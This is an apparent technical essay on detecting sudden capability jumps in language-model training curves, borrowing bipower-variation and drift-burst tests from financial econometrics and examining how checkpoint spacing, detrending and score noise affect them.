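A benchmark score can jump even when the model's behaviour changes gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues made the best-known argument of this kind, that a pass-or-fail metric can make a smooth rise in the probability of a correct answer look like a sudden jump. For example, Aoyama and colleagues' models choose among 50,257 possible tokens, and accuracy counts only the top choice. If the correct token climbs from last place to second, accuracy doesn't change, but moving from second to first earns full credit. In their experiments, accuracy did rise slightly later than the other measures, although all of them rose abruptly.

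Sparse sampling can also make a gradual change look like a jump. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked "attention sinks", heads that put much of their attention on the first token regardless of what that token is, in three models with about a billion active parameters. The share of such heads rose gradually in two of the models. In the third, OLMo 1B, it went from 7% to 70% between adjacent checkpoints at 117 billion and 264 billion tokens, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. But a steady rise of less than half a percentage point per billion tokens would produce the same two numbers.

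OLMo's rise seems faster than the others. In Pythia 1B, the share rose only from 11% to 30% while the number of tokens more than tripled, whereas OLMo's rise took little more than a doubling. Still, the data can't show whether OLMo's share jumped or rose gradually. Sparse checkpoints can hide a transition too. Chen and colleagues found that the checkpoints released with other BERT models were too far apart to show the exact timing of the spike in grammatical structure or a clear break in BLiMP accuracy.

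Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make the same point about curves of capability against model size in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to safety. They note that a smooth trend can look like a break when five models span many orders of magnitude. They cite Ruan and colleagues, who reanalysed abilities that others had called emergent and could predict them accurately.

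Chance can produce an apparent gain even when the model's ability is constant. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 5 points. If each checkpoint gets new questions, the difference between two checkpoints' scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points. A rise of 14 points or more will occur in roughly one comparison in forty, so a run with 100 checkpoints should contain two or three such rises.

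These explanations don't account for every case. Chen and colleagues replaced BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability of the correct sentence and still saw the break. The breaks also remained when they plotted their curves against the distance the model's parameters had travelled, which they did in case the optimiser had begun taking longer steps.

Shah and colleagues find much of the measurement argument convincing but raise a more practical objection. People often care about the pass-or-fail result itself, such as whether a program works. Researchers may also find the smooth metric only after a sudden gain has surprised them, which makes the metric less useful for prediction.

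If the flags come from faulty measurement, fixing the measurement should remove them. Rescoring the same checkpoints with a graded metric would remove a flag caused by the metric, and using many more questions would remove one caused by chance. Adding checkpoints between the existing ones is particularly informative, because the flag should grow stronger if the jump is real, as it did for the dollar in January 1988, and fade if the change is a continuous rise.

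### Fast but continuous progress

Shah and colleagues base their safety plans on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to these inputs. They don't assume smooth progress in calendar time, because if AI systems begin to automate AI research, the inputs could grow very quickly, and capabilities with them.

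Their main argument is that progress on a heavily researched goal depends on many subproblems. Some are complements, each of little use without the others, so suddenly solving one leaves another as the bottleneck. Other subproblems can substitute for each other, so overall progress is a sum of many contributions, and their ups and downs partly cancel as long as they don't all move together. Researchers also tend to take the easiest improvements first, so a single insight that transforms even one subproblem becomes harder to find.

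To see how averaging affects a jump test, suppose a benchmark with 67 categories, like BLiMP, reports the average accuracy across them, and accuracy in a category jumps from 50% to 90% when the model learns it.

| What happens | Rise in the average (points) | Sum of squared jumps in the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One category jumps | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| All 67 jump, at different times | 40 | 24 |
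| All 67 jump at once | 40 | 1,600 |

If N categories each jump by c points at different times, each jump raises the average by c/N points. The average rises by c points in total, but the squared jumps sum to c²/N, so they add only 1/N as much to its quadratic variation as a single c-point jump would. With ordinary checkpoint spacing, 67 steps of 0.6 points would look like steady learning.

Sudden changes inside a model can therefore occur even when overall progress is smooth. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports this view. In its experiments, individual capabilities appeared abruptly as models learned particular attention patterns, at times that varied with the random start. Many such changes added together can produce a smooth fall in loss. Larger models learned the patterns faster on average, which would explain why capabilities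 seem to emerge as models get larger.

Induction heads are closer to the last row of the table. They help with almost any text that repeats itself, and the overall loss shows a bump when they form. Broad measures therefore change continuously only if such general events are rare. Shah and colleagues accept this, and can tolerate sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general, because a spike in one narrow skill usually leaves other skills as bottlenecks.

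Most of Shah and colleagues' evidence compares models of different sizes. In one study they cite, forecasts of broad benchmark scores for models with ten times more compute were off by up to 20 percentage points, so a considerable surprise is still possible. In another, researchers predicted the average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the compute. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90% in one step, and the two they describe each involved a roughly tenfold or larger increase in compute. A single training run also adds compute and data gradually, so the assumption should apply there too, but these comparisons don't test that directly.

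AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for abrupt progress in the history of other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures abrupt progress in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a technology that had been improving by 2 units a year went from 600 units to 800 in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in that time, a discontinuity of 95 years.

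The group examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress. Ten events produced discontinuities of more than a century that clearly departed from the earlier trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable equaled 2,085 years of progress in message speed, and nuclear weapons equaled about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit weight of explosive. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

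Neither of the two AI trends that AI Impacts examined had a discontinuity of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The other was image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom, won a major competition in 2012. The earlier trend for image recognition covered only two years, however. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews arguments that artificial general intelligence will be an exception. It finds them unconvincing but calls the matter an open question.

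AI Impacts compares a gain with the drift (the average rate of progress), while the bipower test compares it with the diffusion (the size of ordinary fluctuations). Suppose a score rises by 0.1 points per checkpoint on average and fluctuates with a standard deviation of 5 points. A 4-point gain equals 40 checkpoints of progress at that rate, but it is less than one standard deviation.

The historical measure also depends on how one extends the old trend. Records for the tonnage of British warships contain eleven discontinuities if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none larger than ten years of progress if one expects a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster. If a score has stayed at zero, any gain counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts sets such cases aside, but many of the most dramatic-looking capability curves begin flat at zero.

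More recent AI trends are mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores of released models and checked how well each predicted later scores. On three of its four measures, progress had accelerated. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, a single straight line fitted best, though Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

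This doesn't contradict approximate continuity, because the horizontal axis is calendar time and the inputs also changed. Around the same time, companies began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so it is hard to tell a jump from a steepening trend even with these data.

If progress is continuous in its inputs, the test should flag few jumps on broad benchmarks within a training run. It may still flag jumps on narrow tasks, so the breadth of the benchmark matters as much as the number of flags.

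### The forecasting dispute as drift, diffusion and jumps

The decomposition behind the bipower test also clarifies a wider argument about forecasting AI. A Lévy process is a random path whose increments over separate periods are independent and, for periods of equal length, follow the same distribution. Any such process is the sum of a steady drift, a Brownian diffusion and a jump process. Models built from Lévy processes can describe a very wide range of possible futures, so people who disagree about AI progress can say which of these three terms they think matters.

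Gradualists think that removing the jump term would barely change the forecast date of a milestone. Their opponents think that removing the diffusion term would barely change it, and expect the milestone to arrive through a rare, large jump. Both terms may also matter, in which case ordinary trends are a good guide most of the time but occasionally fail badly.

This helps explain why the two sides treat history differently. Diffusions resemble each other, and their volatility can be estimated from ordinary data, so a gradualist can learn from past trends, even in unrelated technologies. Rare jumps leave little trace before they happen. If a kind of jump occurs on average once in 20 training runs, there is a 61% chance that ten runs will contain none (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61), so we could infer little about the next run from ten runs without a jump.

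A milestone such as being able to do a researcher's job is either met or not, so a model reaches it abruptly even if its underlying ability improves smoothly. The abrupt change is therefore not evidence of a jump in ability.

### Where the views part

The views differ least on steepness. Chen and colleagues' BERT models acquired grammar over thousands of updates, and calling this a breakthrough does not require the path to be mathematically discontinuous. Shah and colleagues also count a sufficiently drastic acceleration relative to inputs as a jump. A flag that could come from either a break or a steep rise would therefore not show which view is right.

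The disagreement about noise is over what should recur when a test or a training run is repeated. If a gain is a measurement error, it should disappear when the same checkpoint is tested again with new questions. Training the model again is a different check, because *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that a real transition can move when the random start changes. A gain that doesn't reappear at the same step in a second run may therefore still have been real in the first. Induction heads are easier to check by retraining, since Aoyama and colleagues found that their timing varied little across three random starts.

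People disagree about which metric to use partly because they have different purposes. Someone studying how a model learns may prefer to track the probability of a correct answer and regard a jump in accuracy as an illusion. Someone deciding whether the model can carry out a cyberattack cares about the jump in successful attempts, even if the underlying probabilities rose smoothly.

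## Whether the test can tell a jump from a steep, smooth rise

A share price has almost no trend over five minutes. If a share gains 8% a year on average and has an annual volatility of 20%, its average gain in five minutes of trading is about 0.0004%. The standard deviation of its random movement over the same period is about 0.14%, roughly 350 times as large. This ratio grows as observations become more frequent, because drift (the average gain) shrinks faster than diffusion (the random movement). *The drift burst hypothesis* (Christensen, Oomen and Renò, 2020) explains that econometricians usually leave drift out of their theory for this reason.

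Traders also help keep drift small in markets. When a steep rise in a price is predictable, they buy early to profit from it, which removes the rise. Nothing comparable happens in training, which is meant to produce a trend.

Suppose the score that rises smoothly by 40 points also has a diffusion with a standard deviation of 5 points over the same stretch. If the stretch is divided into n equal intervals, the drift in each is 40/n points and the standard deviation of the diffusion is 5/√n points. The two are equal when n is 64. To match the share's drift-to-diffusion ratio of 1 to 350, the rise would have to contain nearly eight million intervals.

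### A rise over k intervals

Suppose a score is flat, rises by the same amount d in each of k consecutive checkpoint intervals, and is then flat again, with no randomness at all. RV is kd². Only neighbouring pairs inside the rise contribute to BV, and there are k − 1 of them, so BV is (π/2)(k − 1)d². The size of the rise cancels, and the bipower ratio is

BV/RV = (π/2) × (k − 1)/k

| Intervals in the rise (k) | Bipower ratio |
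| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.41 |
| Limit | 1.57 |

The test can't distinguish a rise that fits into one interval from a jump. A rise over two intervals gives a ratio of 0.79, which the test flags under the threshold for steady volatility if the series has at least 36 increments. A rise over three or more intervals gives a ratio above 1, so the test can't flag it.

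The factor π/2 corrects for the uneven sizes of random increments. Equal increments don't need this correction, so it raises their ratio above 1. The limit of 1.57 also applies to curved rises, because neighbouring increments of a smooth curve become nearly equal as the intervals shrink.

The smooth learner's score climbs steadily from 20% to 60% between steps 5,000 and 6,000. Suppose the score is flat for the rest of a 50,000-step run.

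| Steps between checkpoints | Increments in the run | Intervals in the rise | Ratio | 5% threshold | Flag? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0.82 | Yes |
| 500 | 100 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.87 | Yes |
| 250 | 200 | 4 | 1.18 | 0.91 | No |
| 100 | 500 | 10 | 1.41 | 0.94 | No |

The model learns in exactly the same way in every row. Going from 100 increments to 200 reverses the verdict.

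Even at a fixed spacing, the result can depend on where the checkpoints fall. In the second row, the rise starts at a checkpoint. If all the checkpoints were 250 steps later, the increments would be 10, 20 and 10 points instead of 20 and 20, and the ratio would be 1.05. With this spacing, the test flags the rise only if it starts within about 55 steps of a checkpoint.

The loss in Chen and colleagues' BERT models fell steeply over about 10,000 steps. If checkpoints were saved every 10,000 steps, that fall could look like a jump. Saving them every 1,000 steps would spread the fall over ten intervals and raise the ratio.

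A long rise can also hide a real jump. Suppose a score gains one point in each of 40 intervals and also jumps by five points in the middle, so one increment is 6 and the others are 1. RV is 39 + 36 = 75. Two of the products of adjacent increments are 6 and the other 37 are 1, so they sum to 49. Multiplying by π/2 gives a BV of 77.0, and the ratio of BV to RV is 1.03. The jump would be obvious on a plot, but the test doesn't flag it. If the one-point movements had been random, with a standard deviation of one point, the same jump would have lowered the ratio to about 0.76, just below the 0.80 threshold for flagging a jump.

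Doubling the number of checkpoints helps here too, but this time the test goes from not detecting a jump to detecting one. There are now 79 increments of half a point and one of 5.5 points. RV is 50 and BV is 38.9, so BV/RV is 0.78, well below the threshold of 0.86 for 80 increments.

Random fluctuation reduces the effect of a trend. For the 40-point rise with a 5-point diffusion, the ratio of expected BV to expected RV is 1.20 with 16 intervals in the rise, 1.05 with 64 and 1.00 with 256. The test can therefore handle far more drift than a share price has, but it needs about 200 checkpoints in the steep part of the curve, where most training runs have only a few.

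### Jumps that disappeared in finer data

Researchers in finance have already faced this problem. Christensen and colleagues used individual trades, timed to the millisecond, to recompute the share of price variation due to jumps. They had more than four billion observations from January 2007 to March 2011. To reduce the bounce between buying and selling prices, they averaged neighbouring prices before computing their versions of RV and BV. The table gives the average share due to jumps, in percent, at three resolutions.

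| | Individual trades | Five-minute returns | 15-minute returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 Dow Jones shares | 1.3 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Three currency pairs | 0.4 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Two share-index funds | −1.3 | 3.9 | 8.5 |

The negative figure is due to sampling error. For each of the 35 assets, the estimate was lowest with individual trades and highest with 15-minute returns.

Averaging might have smoothed real jumps away, so they also checked the raw prices. They first located jumps in the five-minute returns with Lee and Mykland's test, which divides each return by a local estimate of volatility. For the Dow shares, the test found about one jump a week, with an average size of 1.1%. The largest break between neighbouring prices within those same five-minute intervals averaged 0.08%, so most of the apparent jumps were fast movements through many intermediate prices.

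In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% and recovered within half an hour. Bipower variation on five-minute data gives a highly significant result for a jump that day, but Christensen and colleagues found hardly any jumps in the record of individual trades, only a period of extreme volatility.

A short burst of volatility lowers the bipower ratio for much the same reason as a short rise. Suppose volatility triples for 15 minutes of an eight-hour session. With 32 returns in the session, the burst fills a single return, whose variance is nine times that of the others, and bipower variation multiplies this return only by neighbours from calm periods. By a rough calculation, the apparent share of jumps is about 10%, although the path is continuous. With 320 returns, the burst covers ten, which are mostly multiplied by each other, and the apparent share falls to about 1%.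 Christensen and colleagues simulated this burst 10,000 times and also found that the false jump share grew as the data became coarser.

This also limits what we can conclude from the eight large moves in the dollar that Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard matched to announcements. The matches show that the test found real events, but each move fits into one five-minute return, so the ratio would be low whether the dollar jumped or moved smoothly over four minutes.

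Christensen and colleagues don't conclude that models with jumps are useless. A trader who checks prices once an hour can lose as much from a sharp continuous move as from a discontinuity. Similarly, for a developer who evaluates every thousandth step, a 40-point gain since the last check can matter as much if the rise was smooth as if it was sudden. The test's flag is then correct about the change in score between evaluations, but it isn't evidence about how the model learned.

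Volatility bursts leave something unexplained, however. Higher volatility scatters prices more widely in both directions, yet many of these episodes were steady moves in one direction. *The drift burst hypothesis* attributes them to drift that briefly becomes enormous. In its model, the slope at time t before a burst at time τ is

a/(τ − t)^α, with α between 1/2 and 1

In the last interval of length Δ before the burst, the drift then moves the price by an amount proportional to Δ^(1−α). With α = 0.75, this is the fourth root of Δ, which shrinks more slowly than the square root of Δ, the rate for diffusion, so shorter intervals do not make the drift negligible near the burst.

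The paper finds drift bursts by comparing the average price movement in a short window with the local volatility. It found more than a thousand bursts, or about one a week, in six heavily traded futures contracts, mostly from 2012 to 2017. Prices partly or fully reversed after roughly two thirds of them. The rest were what economists call gradual jumps, in which the price moves quickly but continuously to a new level and stays there. A capability that a model acquires within a few hundred updates and keeps would look much like a gradual jump.

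The drift-burst test reacts to jumps and steep rises in the opposite way from the bipower test. A simplified version divides the total movement in a window by the square root of the sum of squared increments. A noiseless rise made up of k equal increments of size d gives kd/(√k × d) = √k, while a single jump of any size gives 1, because it increases the numerator and the denominator equally. (In the published test, which gives recent observations more weight, a jump gives √2.) If both tests were run on a capability curve, a significant drift burst with a high bipower ratio would indicate fast, continuous learning. But the lowest critical value for which the paper counts events is 4, and √k reaches 4 only at 16 intervals, so neither test would detect a rise over three to 15 intervals.

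### Removing the trend

The obvious remedy for drift is to subtract it before testing. In *Volatility Estimation and Jump Detection for drift-diffusion Processes*, Laurent and Shi (2018) measured how much this helps the Lee–Mykland test, which uses bipower variation to estimate local volatility. They simulated days of 80 five-minute returns with one jump of 0.6 times the day's volatility, and set the test to give a false alarm on 1% of days.

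The test found the jump on about 88% of days without drift, but on almost none with strong drift. Their settings imply that the loss is nearly total once the drift in each interval is about nine tenths of the diffusion's standard deviation, which is close to the ratio for the 40-point rise with 64 intervals. The trend inflates the bipower estimate of volatility, so the jump looks ordinary by comparison. Denser data largely solved the problem, since power was close to 100% in nearly all their settings with one-minute returns.

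Lee and Mykland had proposed subtracting the average return from the return under test. This correction made no difference because the volatility estimate stayed inflated. Laurent and Shi instead subtracted the median return from every return, including those used to compute BV. The median is better than the mean because one jump hardly moves it. Power returned to about 88%, with a false alarm rate near 1%.

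On 21 years of five-minute returns for the NASDAQ share index, their version found 984 jumps and the original found 864. On 87 days, only their version found a jump. They plotted four of those days, picked at random, and all four had a strong trend. Nobody knows the true number of jumps in the index, so the simulations are better evidence that the extra detections are correct. But the simulations used a test of single returns, and the gain in power may differ for the bipower ratio.

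The correction works in the example with 39 increments of 1 and one of 6 because the slope is constant. The median increment is 1, and subtracting it leaves 39 zeros and a 5, so the ratio drops from 1.03 to 0. But if the same 40 intervals are part of a run of 200 and the score is flat for the other 160, the median increment is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing. Subtracting the mean increment lowers the ratio only to 0.96, still above the threshold of 0.91.

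A capability curve with changing slope needs a flexible trend, such as a moving average, and someone has to choose its width. Suppose a score is flat over 100 increments except for one real jump, and we subtract from each increment the average of the w increments centred on it. The estimated trend then includes part of the jump. The following table shows what remains of the jump after the subtraction, along with the adjusted statistic, whose 5% critical value is −1.645.

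| Width of the moving average (w) | Ratio after subtraction | Adjusted statistic | Flag? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.6 | No |
| 5 | 0.79 | −1.0 | No |
| 9 | 0.48 | −2.5 | Yes |
| 21 | 0.22 | −6.0 | Yes |

A narrow average includes the jump in the trend, so detrending removes most of the evidence for it. A wide one preserves the jump but also leaves steep learning in the data, which can mask the jump. To choose the width, an analyst has to decide how quickly a smooth learner could plausibly improve, which is the question the test was supposed to settle. Anyone who reports a flag after detrending should at least fix the width in advance or report results for several widths.

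Andersen, Li and colleagues, in *Volatility measurement with pockets of extreme return persistence*, avoid fitting a trend by estimating volatility from the differences between consecutive returns, in which a steady trend cancels. This works well for measuring volatility but poorly as preparation for the bipower test. A steady rise over several intervals has increments 0, d, d, d, 0, and their differences are d, 0, 0, −d. Each end of the rise becomes an isolated spike, so BV is zero and the test would detect two jumps in a continuous curve. A real jump has differences d and −d side by side, for which the ratio is 0.79.

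The differencing estimator is also less precise than RV and BV. *Realized Candlestick Wicks* (Li, Nolte and colleagues, 2025) gives its sampling variance as 3, on the scale where RV has 2 and BV 2.609. The paper's own estimator has a variance of about 0.72. For each interval, it takes the range between the highest and lowest price and subtracts the absolute change from start to finish. A jump or a steep trend adds about equally to both, so it cancels out. Applying this estimator to training would require evaluating the model many times between two checkpoints to find the highest and lowest scores. The paper also derives a test from the estimator, but it tests for jumps and extreme trends together and does not show which occurred.

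A more promising way to tell a jump from a steep rise is to multiply neighbouring increments without taking absolute values. *Realized Drift* (Laurent, Renò and Shi, 2022) uses a similar idea, detecting drift from the autocovariance of returns, which measures whether neighbouring returns tend to move together. A diffusion's signed products average zero and a jump adds little, but a steady rise of d points per interval over k intervals adds (k − 1)d². For a 40-point rise over ten intervals, the signed products add up to 144, compared with an RV of 160. For a 40-point jump between flat stretches, they add up to 0, compared with an RV of 1,600. This method needs no smoothing width, but it can't distinguish a jump from a rise that fits into one interval, and errors in the scores tend to make the products negative.

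No correction can recover what happened between two checkpoints. Christensen and colleagues could use a record of every trade, but most training runs keep no such record. The closest substitute is to restart training from the last checkpoint before the gain, with the same data in the same order, and save the model more often. This takes extra computing, and small numerical differences between runs can shift the gain, but it addresses the question more directly than any adjustment to the statistic.

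### Does training follow a continuous path?

So far a smooth rise has counted as a false alarm and a jump as a true detection. That distinction assumes that training without a jump follows a continuous path, which may not be true. Each update moves the parameters in a direction estimated from a random batch of examples, and researchers call the error in this estimate gradient noise. A checkpoint interval may contain a thousand updates, so in practice the assumption depends on whether their sum behaves like a piece of Brownian motion or a few huge updates dominate it.

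Some researchers model training as a diffusion. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, model the late phase of training as Brownian motion with a pull towards a low point of the loss. The usual justification is the central limit theorem, since the noise is an average over many examples and averages of many independent terms tend to be normal. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations*, tested the idea by finding an efficient way to simulate the diffusion. The simulation matched the training and final accuracy of common networks reasonably well.

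Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) proposed the rival view in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*. They measured gradient noise in several image classifiers and found extreme values far more often than a normal distribution would produce them. They therefore modelled training with a Lévy process whose increments follow a stable distribution with α below 2. The chance of a shock larger than x then falls roughly as x^(−α), and the variance is infinite. Brownian motion is the limiting case α = 2.

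If the noise is normal and each update has a standard deviation of 1, the sum of a thousand updates has a standard deviation of about 32, and the largest single shock in one direction is typically a little over 3. If α is below 2, the largest shock is of the same order as the whole sum, however many updates there are. The path then has jumps at every scale and no Brownian part, so the test's null hypothesis is false throughout training. A rejection would be evidence of gradient noise rather than of a new skill.

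The main objection to the heavy-tail claim concerns how to measure the noise. *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2021) pointed out that the 2019 analysis had pooled the noise of all parameters at one step, which can create the appearance of heavy tails. If 99 parameters have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the hundredth has a standard deviation of 100, the pooled values appear to contain rare, very large shocks, even though each parameter's noise is normal. When the paper compared different batches instead, the noise looked close to normal. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2023) later used formal statistical tests and found heavy tails across parameters but usually not across iterations. Only the variation across iterations bears on whether a path jumps.

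Battash, Wolf and Lindenbaum (2024) disagreed, reporting in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that stable distributions fit the noise better, with a tail that differs between parameters. Part of the conflict may come from differences in the networks and batch sizes studied. Panigrahi, Somani and colleagues (2019) found that the noise looked normally distributed for batches of 256 or more, at least early in training. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2020) found no heavy tails in an image classifier but did find them in BERT, which is closer to the models whose capability curves people worry about.

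The diffusion model seems the safer approximation for large language models, mainly because developers usually train them with large batches and clip the gradient, scaling it down whenever it exceeds a set length. Clipping limits how far a single batch can move the model, so heavy-tailed gradient noise doesn't necessarily produce giant updates.

Moreover, all of these measurements concern the parameters, while the bipower test would use scores, and parameters can jump without changing the scores. Suppose a model's output depends on the product of two weights. If the weights jump from 2 and 3 to 3 and 2, the product is still 6. Large networks have many such equivalences. For instance, swapping two neurons together with all their connections changes thousands of weights but leaves every answer the same. A weight can also jump in a part of the network that the test questions don't use.

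If a score varies smoothly with the parameters, it can jump only when they do, but it may still rise very steeply while they change slowly. For example, Dong's circuits contribute almost nothing until the last component is in place, so the score would climb quickly while that component forms. Whether that rise spans one checkpoint interval or ten depends on how often someone saved the model.

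## Whether noise and dependence between scores mislead the test

Saving checkpoints more often shows a rise in more detail, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate. A score can be off by a point whether the previous checkpoint came 1,000 steps earlier or ten. As checkpoints get closer together, the real change between consecutive scores therefore shrinks relative to the errors.

### Errors in neighbouring increments

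Suppose each measured score is the model's true ability plus an independent error with standard deviation ω. The increment from checkpoint i − 1 to checkpoint i is then

(change in ability) + eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁

An error in one score changes two increments, in opposite directions. For example, if a model's ability stays at 50% but one checkpoint scores 47% by chance, the scores 50, 50, 47, 50, 50 have increments of 0, −3, 3 and 0.

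If ability doesn't change, each increment has variance 2ω². Neighbouring increments share one error, so their covariance is −ω² and their correlation is −ω²/2ω² = −1/2. Increments two apart share no error and are uncorrelated.

The factor π/2 in bipower variation assumes that neighbouring increments are independent. To see what happens when they aren't, let U and V be standard normal variables with correlation r. We can build them from two independent standard normal variables X and Y:

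U = X and V = rX + √(1 − r²) Y

In polar coordinates, X = R cos θ and Y = R sin θ. The angle θ is uniform and independent of R, and R² averages 2. If α is the angle whose sine is r, then V = R sin(θ + α), and the product is

UV = R² cos θ sin(θ + α) = (R²/2) × (sin(2θ + α) + r)

So the mean of |UV| is the average of |sin φ + r| over all angles φ. That integral is elementary and gives (2/π)(√(1 − r²) + r arcsin r). After multiplication by π/2, the bipower ratio tends to

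√(1 − r²) + r arcsin r

| Correlation between neighbours (r) | Bipower ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 or −0.25 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 or −0.5 | 1.13 |
| 0.75 or −0.75 | 1.30 |
| 1 or −1 | 1.57 |

The sign of r makes no difference because the ratio uses absolute values. With either sign, a large increment tends to have a large neighbour, and their product raises BV. This dependence therefore biases the test against finding jumps. The value at r = 1 is the limit we gave earlier for a long smooth rise.

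Real scores would contain both errors and some diffusion. If the errors have variance ω² and the diffusion has variance s² per interval, the correlation between neighbouring increments is −ω²/(s² + 2ω²), which approaches −1/2 as the checkpoints get closer and s² shrinks. The table gives approximate ratios of expected BV to expected RV when the earlier diffusion has a standard deviation of 5 points over the whole stretch, every score has an error of half a point, and ability jumps once by 5 points. The last column is for a corrected version of BV that multiplies each increment by the one two places after it.

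| Number of intervals | 5% threshold | Without errors | With errors | With errors, skipping one increment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.97 |

Without errors, the jump becomes more obvious with every increase in the number of checkpoints. With errors, the ordinary ratio just misses the threshold at 100 intervals and is nowhere near it at 1,000. The errors alone contribute 2ω² to RV in every interval, which adds up to 50 points squared over 100 intervals and 500 over 1,000, while the squared jump stays at 25. (The thresholds assume independent increments, so they are only a rough guide in the last two columns.)

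### Skipping one increment

Financial economists met this problem because recorded prices also contain errors, such as the bounce between buying and selling prices. Huang and Tauchen (2005), in *The Relative Contribution of Jumps to Total Price Variance*, showed by theory and simulation that such noise biases the bipower test against detecting jumps. They also found that a simple lag corrects the bias. Instead of multiplying neighbours, one computes

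(π/2) × (|y₁||y₃| + |y₂||y₄| + … + |yₙ₋₂||yₙ|)

and spaces out the products in the quarticity estimate in the same way. Increments two apart share no error, so without jumps the ratio goes back to 1. In their data, jumps accounted for about 7% of the variance of stock-market prices.

The repair has a price on a capability curve. Suppose a score rises by the same amount in each of k intervals and is flat before and after. Only k − 2 of the skipped products now lie inside the rise, so for k of at least 2 the ratio is

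(π/2) × (k − 2)/k

| Intervals in the rise (k) | Ratio when skipping one increment | Increments in the run needed for a flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.52 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.94 | about 500 |
| 6 | 1.05 | never |

The ordinary test wrongly flags a smooth rise as a jump only if the rise lasts one or two intervals. With the repair, the ratio is below 1 for smooth rises of up to five intervals, but the test flags a five-interval rise only in a very long run.

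The smooth learner's 40-point rise takes four intervals when checkpoints are 250 steps apart. The ordinary test correctly gives no flag, but skipping one increment lowers the ratio from 1.18 to 0.79, below the threshold of 0.91, and so produces a false flag.

That calculation assumes error-free scores, which wouldn't need the repair. With errors of half a point, the ratio for the smooth learner is about 0.89, and the test still flags a jump. With errors of one point, the ratio is about 0.96, and the test flags nothing. A true jump of 40 points would still give a ratio of about 0.27 with one-point errors. So the repair does the most harm on very clean curves, and it makes sense to estimate the noise before deciding whether to use it.

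### How noisy checkpoint scores are

The best measurements come from *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), which studies how far developers can trust benchmark results from small models. It covers 465 models and 30 benchmarks. To measure noise, the researchers trained 20 models with about a billion parameters each and evaluated 3,200 of their intermediate checkpoints. Ten of the models differed only in their random initialization, and the other ten only in the order of their training data.

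They prefer to measure noise as the standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores, divided by the mean score. A model's ability changes little late in training, so most of the variation in these scores is noise. Benchmarks that were noisy by this measure were also noisy over the whole run (R² = 0.95), between data orders (R² = 0.86) and between random starts (R² = 0.82). It therefore seems reasonable to estimate a benchmark's general noisiness from the end of a run.

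On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, scores spanned 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models. Thirty independent normal draws span about 4.1 standard deviations on average, so this range suggests errors of about 0.4 points per score. Heineman and colleagues give a noise level of 2.1% of the mean score for the smallest OLMo 2 model, or about 0.8 points for a model that scores 40%. Errors of half a point to a point therefore seem realistic for this benchmark.

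Noise levels on other benchmarks differ greatly. The table shows the standard deviation of scores over the last 30 checkpoints, as a percentage of the mean, for the OLMo 2 models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Task | 1.5 billion | 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | Choose the right continuation of a text | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 2.1 | 1.4 |
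| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 15.3 | 2.4 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 25.1 | 4.7 |
| Minerva MATH 500 | Competition mathematics | 53.9 | 8.9 |

The mathematics and programming tests, where people have most reason to look for sudden gains, are the noisiest relative to their scores. They are also much noisier for the small model, which can solve few of the problems. The fluctuations probably change size within a single run too, as the model begins to solve some problems. The bipower test tolerates such gradual changes, but an analyst shouldn't assume one noise level for the whole curve.

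### Why the same questions give smaller errors

The binomial standard error for a test of 1,000 questions is much larger than 0.4 points. If a model answers each question correctly with probability 50%, the error is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.6 points. The scores of thirty checkpoints with errors of that size would typically span about 6.5 points, almost four times the range on ARC Challenge.

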